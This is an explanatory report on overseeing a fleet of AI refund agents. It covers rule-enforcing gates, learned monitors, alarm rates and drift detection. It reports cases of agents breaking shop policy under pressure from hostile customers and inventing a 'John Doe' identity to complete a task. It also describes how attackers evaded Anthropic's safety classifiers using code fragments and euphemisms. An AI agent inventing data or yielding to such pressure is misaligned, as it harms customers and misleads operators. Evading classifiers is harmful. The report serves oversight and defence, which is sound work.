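- disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every output. The article requires individual checks only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Since the lawmakers wrote an explicit rule there, the natural reading is that overseeing the system as a whole can be enough elsewhere.

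DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard, has separate headings for retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, continuous monitoring, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the final wording may differ. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying this part of the Act.

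System-level oversight still has to be effective, and that is hard to demonstrate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address this requirement. Telling reviewers about automation bias may make them aware of it without helping them catch more errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address causes of the bias in the design and context of the work. Results from planted failures would give an operator much stronger evidence of effective oversight than a record of staff training. The draft standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which suggests that such evidence may become normal.

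The power to override or reverse outputs is the most demanding item for a fast fleet. If a person takes ten seconds to notice a fault and press the stop button, a fleet like the retailer's makes another 20,000 decisions. That is too late to stop any irreversible payments among them, so an operator that wants its overseers to be able to intervene in time has to delay such payments until a person or a program has checked them.

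## Blocking decisions that break a stated rule

At 2,000 decisions per second, only a program can check every decision against a rule, and only if the rule is precise enough to compute. A policy gate is a program that sits between the agents and their tools and uses fixed rules to allow or refuse each action before it takes effect.

### How a gate handles one action

For each action that a refund agent proposes, the gate does the following:

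1. It intercepts the tool call before the tool runs. The agents must have no other way to reach the tool, so the retailer should give the payment system's password to the gate and not to the agents.
2. It turns the call into an event, a short record such as "refund, order 5512, $40". The event leaves out the conversation, so a customer cannot talk the gate into an exception.
3. It works out how the event would change its state, which is what it stores about the past, such as the amount already refunded on the order.
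4. It allows the action and saves the new state, refuses the action and tells the agent why, or escalates the action to a person.

Escalation has to be rare, because every case that the gate sends to the ten reviewers takes time from their random samples.

Suppose the retailer has two rules. The agents must not pay out before the customer has passed an identity check, and the refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

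G (payout → O identity checked)

G (total refunded ≤ amount paid)

Here G means "at every step", the arrow means "only if", and O means "at some earlier step". The second formula compares two amounts, so the gate has to keep a running total for each order.

The first formula is too loose as it stands, because it does not say whose identity the agent checked. An agent could check Alice's identity and then pay out on Bob's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, avoid this problem in Agent-C, their system for enforcing rules on agents. Before an agent can look up an order, Agent-C requires an earlier identity lookup that succeeded and returned the owner of that order. The same condition for refunds would be:

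The agent refunds an order only after an identity check has returned the owner of that order.

The gate can enforce both rules with an automaton, a set of states and the transitions between them. For an order of $120, the state records whether the owner has passed the identity check and how much the agents have refunded.

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Answer | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
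| 1 | Refund $40 | Not checked, $0 | Refuse: no identity check | Not checked, $0 |
| 2 | Check identity (the owner passes) | Not checked, $0 | Allow | Checked, $0 |
| 3 | Refund $40 | Checked, $0 | Allow | Checked, $40 |
| 4 | Refund $100 | Checked, $40 | Refuse: total would be $140 | Checked, $40 |
| 5 | Refund $80 | Checked, $40 | Allow | Checked, $120 |

A refused action must leave the state unchanged. If the gate had added the $100 at step 4 to its total, it would have wrongly refused the $80 at step 5. The gate stores the same two values no matter how long the conversation gets, so its checks do not slow down.

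### What stopping an agent cannot achieve

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it when necessary. Basin (2012) summarises the result as showing that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, such as either of the refund rules, states that something bad never happens. Once a program has broken one, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

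"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property. The agents never visibly break it, because they could always pay later. There is therefore never an action for the gate to block, and blocking one would not get the customer paid. A five-day deadline would let the gate detect a late refund, but stopping the agent on the fifth day would not pay the customer either.

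When the refund gate refuses a payment, it returns an error message and lets the agent continue instead of shutting it down. Schneider saw no material difference between stopping a program and replacing its forbidden step with an acceptable one. A monitor that can also insert actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. For example, the refund gate could issue any overdue payment itself on the fifth day. But the retailer would then have a second program that pays out money, and would need assurance for that one too.

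*Enforceable Security Policies* points out that a monitor also has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances. Checking a rule that the customer's name must not affect the decision requires comparing two conversations, and the gate has access only to the one that took place. The retailer can test for such a rule with metamorphic tests but cannot enforce it at the gate.

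### Checking every decision in time

The gate delays every decision. Suppose it applies 50 rules in turn and each takes a millisecond. A five-second decision then takes 5.05 seconds, and by Little's law the retailer needs 10,100 agents at work instead of 10,000. If the gate instead uses a language model to check whether each action follows the policy, and the check takes 2.7 seconds on average, the retailer needs 15,400 agents and hardware for another 2,000 model calls per second.

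A millisecond per rule is realistic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec, a rule-based gate, takes milliseconds per rule. The survey compares the overhead of six enforcement systems, and only AgentSpec's is given in milliseconds. Fixed rules can also handle far more decisions than the refund fleet makes, as they do in Amazon's authorization engine.

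More elaborate checks take longer. Kamath and colleagues timed agents running the open model Qwen3-32B on whole customer-service tasks. A task took an average of 333 seconds without any gate, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. If Agent-C slowed the refund agents by the same proportion, the retailer would need about 14,400 of them. Some of the extra time may have gone into useful work, because the agents in the study completed more of their tasks with Agent-C.

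The retailer must also decide what happens when a check does not finish. Agent-C allows an action only when its solver confirms that the action is acceptable, so a check that runs out of time blocks the action. Kamath and colleagues set the time limit at two minutes. If every check in the refund fleet took that long, 240,000 decisions would be waiting at once. Letting actions through when the gate fails would avoid the queue but release 120,000 unchecked decisions a minute. The retailer could reasonably let unchecked apologies through and hold unchecked payments.

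### When two agents refund the same order

The limit on total refunds applies to the whole order, across all conversations about it. Suppose a customer who paid $100 opens two chats, each handled by a different agent, and asks for $60 in each.

| Time | Gate's work for agent A | Gate's work for agent B | Total on record | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of $0 | | $0 | $0 |
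| 2 | | Reads a total of $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $60 is within $100: allows | | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | | $60 is within $100: allows | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | Pays $60, saves a total of $60 | | $60 | $60 |
| 6 | | Pays $60, saves a total of $60 | $60 | $120 |

Each refund passes a correct check, but together they exceed the price by $20. Because the gate calculated both totals from $0, the recorded total is also too low, and the gate would still allow another $40 in refunds.

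A test that runs one conversation at a time cannot produce this failure. In live use, if one decision in a million had a competing request on the same order at the wrong moment, the fleet could overpay 173 times a day. A dishonest customer could create many more chances to overpay by opening 20 chats at once and asking for the full $100 in each.

The remedy is to make the check and the update atomic, so that no other operation can come between them. For each refund, the gate sends the database a single instruction to add $60 to the total only if the result is at most $100. The database completes agent A's instruction before it starts agent B's, then rejects B's refund because it would bring the total to $120.

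The gate should reserve the $60 before paying it, and release the reservation if the payment fails. If the payment system does not respond, the money may or may not have moved, so the gate should keep the reservation until someone confirms the outcome. A customer may then wait longer for a legitimate refund, but the total refunded can't exceed the price.

Atomic updates need not slow down the whole fleet, because refunds on different orders do not have to wait for each other. A rule that covers every order is harder to apply quickly. If the retailer limited the fleet's total payments to $100 million a day, every payment would have to update the same number. The retailer could instead divide the limit among 100 copies of the gate, at $1 million each. The fleet could then never exceed $100 million a day, although one copy might refuse payments while others were still below their limits.

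Agent-C's guarantee does not cover the two chats, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data Agent-C checks, such as order records. With 10,000 agents working on the same database, the retailer has to ensure that this assumption holds.

### Rules in AgentSpec and Agent-C

In AgentSpec, an engineer writes each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could make AgentSpec ask a person for approval (the response) when an agent calls the payment tool to issue a refund (the trigger) and the amount is above $500 (the condition). Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, eliminated all hazardous actions by agents controlling robots, and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving.

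Agent-C applies its rules while the model is still writing the tool call. Each time the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads the tool's name and the arguments, such as the order number and the amount.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need, such as how the customer originally paid.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of what the agent has done so far, and asks a solver (a program that decides if logical formulas can all be true together) whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule.
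4. If not, it discards the call and has the model write another.

With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool call and steer the model towards a different call. With a commercial model, whose internal probabilities are not available, it has to send the whole prompt again. If the model doesn't produce an acceptable call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error and does nothing else.

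Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. For each business, they also wrote 17 scenarios in which a hostile customer tries to make the agent break the rules. The table gives the results for the shop. "Conformance" is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and "harm" is the share of hostile scenarios in which it broke them and did what the customer wanted. DynaGuard is a language model that checks actions against rules written in plain English.

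| Agent | Conformance | Tasks completed within the rules | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
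| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

One hostile customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

The 0% for harm is weak evidence by itself. Even if the 34 hostile scenarios for the shop and the airline were a random sample of attacks, seeing no harm in them would still be consistent with a harm rate of about 8%. Kamath and colleagues provide stronger evidence by proving that if an agent has kept to the rules so far, any tool call that Agent-C returns will also keep to them. Because the theorem covers every call, it can support a limit of one wrong payment a year, which a test of 165 ordinary tasks could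 never do. This applies only to failures that the rules describe, and only as long as the theorem's assumptions hold.

Blocking assumes, among other things, that someone has translated the rules correctly. Ferrando (2025) calls this translation labour-intensive and error-prone in *Watchdogs and Oracles*. For instance, Agent-C's formula for the refund policy accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name and does not itself check that the card belongs to the customer.

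Schneider's limit also applies to Agent-C. An engineer can write a rule that an agent must close every file it opens, but Agent-C cannot make the agent do so. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, the run ends in an error state. Agent-C's guarantee for complete runs covers only runs that end normally.

AgentSpec's lower scores should be treated with some caution because Kamath and colleagues, who were testing a competing system, wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison. A plausible explanation for the scores is that AgentSpec cannot refer to the data behind the tools. An agent's earlier actions may not show how the customer paid, so checking a rule about the original payment method requires the order database. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline's ordinary tasks, where Qwen3-32B completed 38.7% within the rules, compared with 35.8% under Agent-C.

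### Predicting a violation before it happens

A gate with fixed rules acts only when the agent proposes a forbidden action. AgentGuard and ProbGuard use earlier behaviour to estimate how likely an agent is to reach a bad outcome, so someone can intervene sooner.

Suppose the logs show what refund agents do after a customer asks for an exception to the policy. In 70% of cases the agent asks for a photograph, in 20% it refuses, and in 10% it promises a refund. After asking for a photograph, it makes a forbidden payment 1% of the time. After a promise, it does so 30% of the time. The chance of a forbidden payment at the start is:

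0.70 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.037

Once the agent has promised a refund, the chance rises from 3.7% to 30%. A monitor that intervenes above 20% would therefore hand the conversation to a person before the agent tried to pay.

ProbGuard uses records of an agent's past runs to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. Dantas and colleagues report that in driving tests it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation with no false alarms. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

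*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that models an agent's behavior as a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. The system updates this model while the agent works, and a second program, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates quantities such as the highest possible chance of success or the expected number of steps to completion. Koohestani applied a working prototype to an agent that repairs software, but gives no measurements of whether it made the agent safer. Developers have to define the model's states by hand, and repeatedly checking a large model could be slow.

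A 65% reduction would still leave the retailer with about 60 of its 173 daily failures. Learned models are also weakest on rare failures. If they estimate probabilities from observed frequencies alone, they assign zero probability to any step that never appeared in the logs. Changing the agents' instructions may also make the learned probabilities outdated, whereas the limit on total refunds stays correct whatever the agents do.

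Dantas and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by warning early about uncertain risks and blocking severe violations that a rule can identify with certainty. This would suit the retailer, which could use the warnings to choose conversations for its reviewers and the gate to stop overpayments.

### When blocking does not lead to a safe result

A gate that refused every action would satisfy both refund rules and serve no customers. Operators therefore also need the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any safety property. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define it for *n* tasks as:

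SSR = (1/*n*) × Σ *R*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ)

*R*ᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task *i* and 0 otherwise. *V*ᵢ is 1 if the agent breaks a safety rule at any point during the task and 0 otherwise. A task that an agent completes by breaking a rule therefore adds nothing.

Sah and colleagues also used τ-bench, with 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. They tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

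- In Tool-Calling, the model proposes an action and the system carries it out immediately.
- In Triad, the same model plans the next step, proposes an action and then acts as a verifier that can reject it. The verifier's own instructions do not include the business's policy.
- Triad-Safety adds the policy rules to the verifier's instructions.

After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues ran each task three times with each model in each design, for a total of 2,970 episodes. A script then checked the episodes for three kinds of violation: acting before an identity check, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented or otherwise unsupported data.

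The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed safely.

| Model and business | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.7% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2%, 0.0% | 20.0%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 26.0%, 5.3% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 4.4% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

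Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes were unsafe, mostly because it used unsupported identifiers. In one Tool-Calling episode, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this. The agent then completed the task without finding out who the customer was.

The "verifier tax" in the title is the extra work a verifier adds. Each episode with a verifier needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. A similar design might more than double the refund fleet's bill for running the model.

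The study's best-known result is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations. The introduction and conclusion describe this figure as a share of episodes, but the results section defines it as the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier stopped. The highest share was 94.1%, for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop.

Even with that definition, the 94.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the violations that got through. The script found unsupported data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's 1,035 shop episodes, so even if every episode in the other two designs contained some, at least 280 of the 345 Triad-Safety episodes must have too. If the verifier missed only 5.9% of violations, and those 280 were the ones it missed, it must have stopped more than 4,400 others. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections, and over 95% of those were a single rejection. The 94.1% probably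 leaves out invented identifiers, because the verifier was instructed to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity, and "John Doe" was an input to such a tool.

The study's results do not support the conclusion Dantas and colleagues draw from them, that enforcement reduces the safe success rate because blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any setting. The John Doe agent had no verifier, so it was not reacting to a block. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating and note that nobody has replicated it.

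The study provides evidence that agents often fail after a rejection. In the Triad-Safety design, GPT-OSS-20B completed 17.4% of shop tasks after a rejection on general policy grounds. Its success rate for all shop tasks was not much higher, at 21.5%, so much of the problem is that the model was already poor at these tasks. Across all models and tasks, the success rate was 7.7% in episodes with both a rejection and a technical error, compared with 21.3% in episodes with neither.

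More attempts would probably not have helped. Only 28 episodes reached three rejections in a row, and in those the verifier gave the same reason each time. Only one of the 28 succeeded.

### Why Agent-C did better on the same benchmark

An agent that does nothing also conforms to the rules, so the 100% conformance that Kamath and colleagues report could occur with a very low rate of safe success. Their closest measure to safe success is the share of tasks completed within the rules, which ranged from 35% to 80% with Agent-C. Sah and colleagues' highest safe success rate was 5.3%.

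Model size explains only part of this difference. Agent-C raised the share of shop tasks that the small model Qwen3-8B completed within the rules from 11.3% to 42.1%. Triad-Safety raised the safe success rate of GLM-4-9B, a model of about the same size, only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

Agent-C checks each call against the order database and blocks every forbidden one, whereas Sah and colleagues' verifier was a prompted language model that the system could overrule after three rejections. Kamath and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate customers, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model.

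The two studies also counted different things as violations. Sah and colleagues count any use of an identifier that does not come from the system's own data. Read literally, this includes an order number that the customer typed in correctly, so the script may have been stricter than a retailer would want. Agent-C's rule for looking up orders requires only that an identity lookup succeeded and returned the order's owner. An agent that tried "John Doe", found nobody and then asked for an email address would break the first rule but not the second.

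Nobody has run both gates on the same models with the same definition of a violation, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. Sah and colleagues propose having a program refuse any tool call containing an identifier that had not appeared in an earlier tool result, which would bring their design closer to Agent-C's. For the refund fleet, the rule should also accept identifiers that the customer supplied, because the agents need an email address or order number to begin a search. Sah and colleagues have not tested the idea, but a fixed rule can check this safety property in milliseconds.

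The retailer also has to account for what happens after a refusal. If the gate stops a $60 payment because the agent skipped the identity check, and the agent then abandons the request, a customer who was owed the money does not get it. Risking a wrongful refusal is usually better than risking a wrong payment, because the retailer can still pay the customer the next day.

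## Detecting other failures and stopping them in time

Fixed rules cannot cover requirements that call for judgement. The retailer may require its agents to pay damage claims only on genuine evidence, but no formula separates a forged receipt from a real one. The retailer needs a learned monitor to catch such failures as they happen. This is a model that reads each decision and the conversation that led to it, then estimates whether the decision is wrong.

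One kind of learned monitor is a classifier. Engineers train it on examples labelled right or wrong, and it scores each new decision. Any score above a threshold chosen by the retailer raises an alarm. Another kind is a model judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions about what to look for. A judge needs no labelled examples but usually costs more to run. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of the agents.

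Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for dangerous requests, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. According to *Exstill* (2026), a technical review of how AI developers screen their traffic, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of what is and isn't allowed, generates artificial examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those. The retailer could similarly describe suspicious receipts in a page of prose instead of a formula.

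People can fool a learned monitor because, unlike the policy gate, it has to read the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which checked the user's message and the model's reply separately. Some scattered a forbidden question across computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that its reply looked harmless on its own.

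Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads the reply together with the message. It cost 50% more to run. Paid attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is about half the rate, although two weaknesses are too few to be sure the difference is real.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the retailer's monitor detects 99% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of correct decisions. If one decision in a million is a failure, the fleet's 172.8 million daily decisions include about 173 failures, and the monitor flags 171 of them. It also raises about 172,800 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

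In general, if *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

When failures are rare, this share depends mostly on how *a* compares with *p*. If false alarms are a thousand times as common as failures, even a monitor that catches every failure will produce about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

The ten reviewers can check 8,400 cases a day. After the 171 real alarms, they have time for 8,229 false ones, so the false alarm rate can be at most 8,229 in 172.8 million, or about one in 21,000.

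| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 172,800 | 0.1% | 206 |
| 0.05% | 86,400 | 0.2% | 103 |
| 0.0048% (1 in 21,000) | 8,229 | 2% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 173 | 50% | Less than one |

Even at one in 21,000, the reviewers would have no time left for their random sample, and 98% of the cases they saw would be correct decisions. The table also assumes 99% detection in every row, but the retailer reduces false alarms by raising the threshold, which lets more failures through.

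Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem in computer security, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

The retailer could avoid human review by automatically blocking every flagged decision, but it would then block about 1,010 correct decisions for each failure it stopped. That makes sense only if a failure does more harm than 1,010 wrongful refusals. Customers would also notice refusals more often than the 0.1% rate per decision, because nearly 1% of nine-step conversations would contain at least one.

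The same monitor would be more useful if it checked only the irreversible payments. There are 1.4 million of those a day, so it would raise about 1,400 false alarms daily, which would take up a sixth of the reviewers' time. They could check each flagged payment before the money left.

### Error rates and costs of deployed classifiers

Most published figures for deployed classifiers come from Anthropic. *Exstill* reports that in the company's 2025 evaluation, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

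Cunningham and colleagues built versions that use less compute and compared them with their own implementation of the earlier design. The third column shows the number of serious weaknesses that paid attackers found.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
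| Message and reply read together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The production version's refusal rate was measured in a month of shadow testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but 0.38% is the rate for the system as published in 2025. Compared with the earlier design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less. Cost fell by a much larger proportion than refusals did.

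The 0.05% covers every refused query, including any real attacks, so the false alarm rate must be slightly lower. The detection rate on live traffic is unknown, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifiers missed. A 0.05% flag rate would send the refund fleet's reviewers 86,400 alarms a day, ten times what they can handle. The retailer's monitor would probably do worse, because forged receipts are harder to tell from real ones than questions about weapons are from ordinary conversation.

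Most of the compute savings come from a cascade, in which a small model screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which quickly discarded the parts where nothing was visible. In Anthropic's two-classifier version, the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic. The total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. Other engineering improvements reduced the total further.

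The first classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's computation, so Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. A probe multiplies numbers that the guarded model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe scores a reply while the model is still writing it, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single spike would not set off an alarm. The probe sends 5.5% of live traffic to a second classifier, and the final score combines the two models' scores. The probe's errors overlap less with the second classifier's than the errors of two separate classifiers do with each other, so the combination catches more.

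At the refund fleet's volume, 5.5% is 110 decisions per second. If a full model judge cost as much as an agent's decision, judging only those decisions would add 5.5% to the bill, while judging every decision would double it. But a retailer that rents a commercial model can't read the model's internal numbers, so it would need a small separate classifier as the first stage. A cascade cannot detect more failures than its first stage does. If the first stage misses 10% of forged receipts, even a perfect judge can't catch them, because they never reach it.

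OpenAI also uses small classifiers to choose what its slower Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid delaying users. That may be fine for a chat message, but the check could finish too late to stop an irreversible payment. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use for misaligned behaviour in the external deployment of its Astra model, which the company says takes significant computing power.

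Storing the evidence costs money too. If a full record of a refund decision took 20 kilobytes, the fleet would produce about 3.5 terabytes a day. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where firms log a sample of data packets, such as one in 1,000. Sampling at that rate would cut the retailer's storage to 3.5 gigabytes a day, but the retailer would have only a one in 1,000 chance of holding the full record of any particular failure. It could instead keep a one-line record of every decision, and full records only for irreversible payments, flagged cases and a random sample.

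### Noticing that the failure rate has changed

An operator may be able to detect a rise in the error rate without knowing which decisions are wrong. A cumulative-sum test, a standard method in industrial quality control, does this by keeping a running score of the evidence that the rate has changed.

Suppose the retailer wants to know quickly if the failure probability jumps from *p*₀, one in a million, to *p*₁, one in 10,000. Suppose also that some automatic signal reveals every failure at once. Each second, the test counts the failures, *k*, among *N* = 2,000 decisions and updates its score:

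*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *k* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) − *N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀))

Each failure adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the score, and each second subtracts 0.198. At the old rate, a failure occurs about every 500 seconds, and the 4.6 points it adds are gone after 23 seconds. At the new rate, a failure occurs every five seconds, so the score rises by an average of 0.2 × 4.605 − 0.198 = 0.723 per second.

The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*. False alarms are then at least e^*h* updates apart on average, by a standard result. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the retailer sets *h* to ln(31.5 million), or 17.3, to get at most about one false alarm a year. The average delay is roughly 17.3/0.723, or 24 seconds, by which time about five wrong decisions have taken effect.

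This calculation is approximate. The score moves in jumps of 4.6, which adds a second or two to the delay. The e^*h* result is only a lower bound, and adding up the ways that unrelated failures could cluster gives roughly one false alarm in 25 years. The test also assumes that failures are independent, but an agent that made five wrong decisions in a row in one conversation could trigger an alarm by itself. The retailer can avoid this by counting each conversation at most once.

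The test is much slower if the only evidence is the reviewers' random sample. They check 8,400 decisions a day, so at the new rate they find 0.84 failures a day, assuming they recognise every one. The score rises by only 3.04 a day and takes nearly six days to reach 17.3, during which the fleet makes about 98,000 wrong decisions.

That threshold is stricter than necessary for this sample, because at the old rate the reviewers would find only about three failures a year. The retailer could instead raise an alarm whenever the reviewers find two failures within five and a half days. This would cause one false alarm in about seven years and reduce the average delay to 2.4 days.

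The noisy monitor from the base-rate calculation is a faster option. It raises about 2.00 alarms per second at the old failure rate and 2.20 at the new one. Nobody could tell which alarms were real, but a cumulative-sum test on the total alarm count would detect the increase in about half an hour.

| Evidence available | Average delay | Failures in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure, automatically | 24 seconds | 5 |
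| Number of alarms from the noisy monitor | 31 minutes | 370 |
| Reviewers' sample, two failures within 5.5 days | 2.4 days | 41,000 |
| Reviewers' sample, same threshold as the first row | Nearly 6 days | 98,000 |

Higher volume speeds up detection only when the signal is automatic. A fleet making 20 decisions per second would trigger the first test after 40 minutes instead of 24 seconds, but it would have made the same five wrong decisions by then. When detection relies on the reviewers' sample, the delay is the same at any volume.

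Small changes take longer to detect. If the failure rate doubled to two in a million, a test designed for a hundredfold jump would almost never detect it. A test designed for a doubling would take about six hours if every failure were visible. The reviewers would need years to detect the doubling, because they would find six failures a year instead of three.

The alarm-count test assumes that the monitor's false alarm rate stays at 0.1%, so a 10% rise in false alarms after Christmas would look the same as a hundredfold rise in failures. The retailer would have to check a sample of alarms to tell the two apart.

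### What operators can observe

A rejected bank transfer produces an automatic signal at once, but most refund failures, such as a missing return, do not. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, suggests that other operators have similar trouble finding signals.

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Their report gives attendance as over 250, but its counts for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into categories, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same ones. Early on, the team also had three language models propose categories, then revised the draft using the participants' comments. The report identifies six kinds of monitoring, shown here with examples from the refund fleet.

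| Kind of monitoring | What the operator checks | In the refund fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Share of damage claims approved |
| Operational | The service and its infrastructure hold up | Delays in reaching the order database |
| Human factors | People understand the system and get good results from it | Customers who return to say they misunderstood an answer |
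| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | The same odd wording from many accounts |
| Compliance | The system follows laws and policies | Refunds paid after the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | The system benefits people broadly | Whether one group of customers waits longer |

Drift belongs to the first kind. A retailer can easily see that damage claims have risen from 5% to 15% of requests, but it can't tell from that increase whether the agents are handling the claims correctly. To find out, it has to compare the agents' decisions with correct answers, which research cited in the report describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also asked how to set a baseline and how far a measurement should move before anyone acts.

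Logs are often fragmented because different parts of a system keep their own records. The model's supplier may hold the record of the agents' reasoning, while a payment company records the transfers and the warehouse records the returns. To find out that an agent refunded a coat the customer kept, the retailer has to match all three sets of records by order number. According to one paper in the review, communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant.

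The report's broadest finding is that validated methods are still at an early stage. Participants did not know which commercial tools anyone had assessed, what exactly to measure, or what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. These opinions come from workshop notes, and nobody measured how common each problem is. The literature search ended in June 2025, so it could not include Anthropic's classifiers that make monitoring cheaper, though these do not supply the missing correct answers.

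### Limiting the damage from a fault

The total harm from a fault is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the harm each failure does and by the time it takes to detect and stop the fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave an example when it introduced new controls for brokers in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). In its example, a faulty program places 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects it for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

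The refund fleet's losses would be smaller but still large. It makes about 16 irreversible payments per second, averaging $60, so an update that made them all wrong would cost $960 per second. The retailer would lose about $115,000 if it took one minute to notice and another to stop the payments, and about $3.5 million if this took an hour in total.

A limited release to 1% of customers would reduce those losses a hundredfold. An automatic halt instead shortens the time during which losses build up, by stopping payments as soon as a test raises an alarm. Nasdaq, the stock exchange operator, offers brokers a "Kill Switch" that blocks new orders and cancels most open ones when a broker exceeds its exposure limit. The switch acts after trades have taken place, so it limits further losses but doesn't prevent the trades that exceeded the limit.

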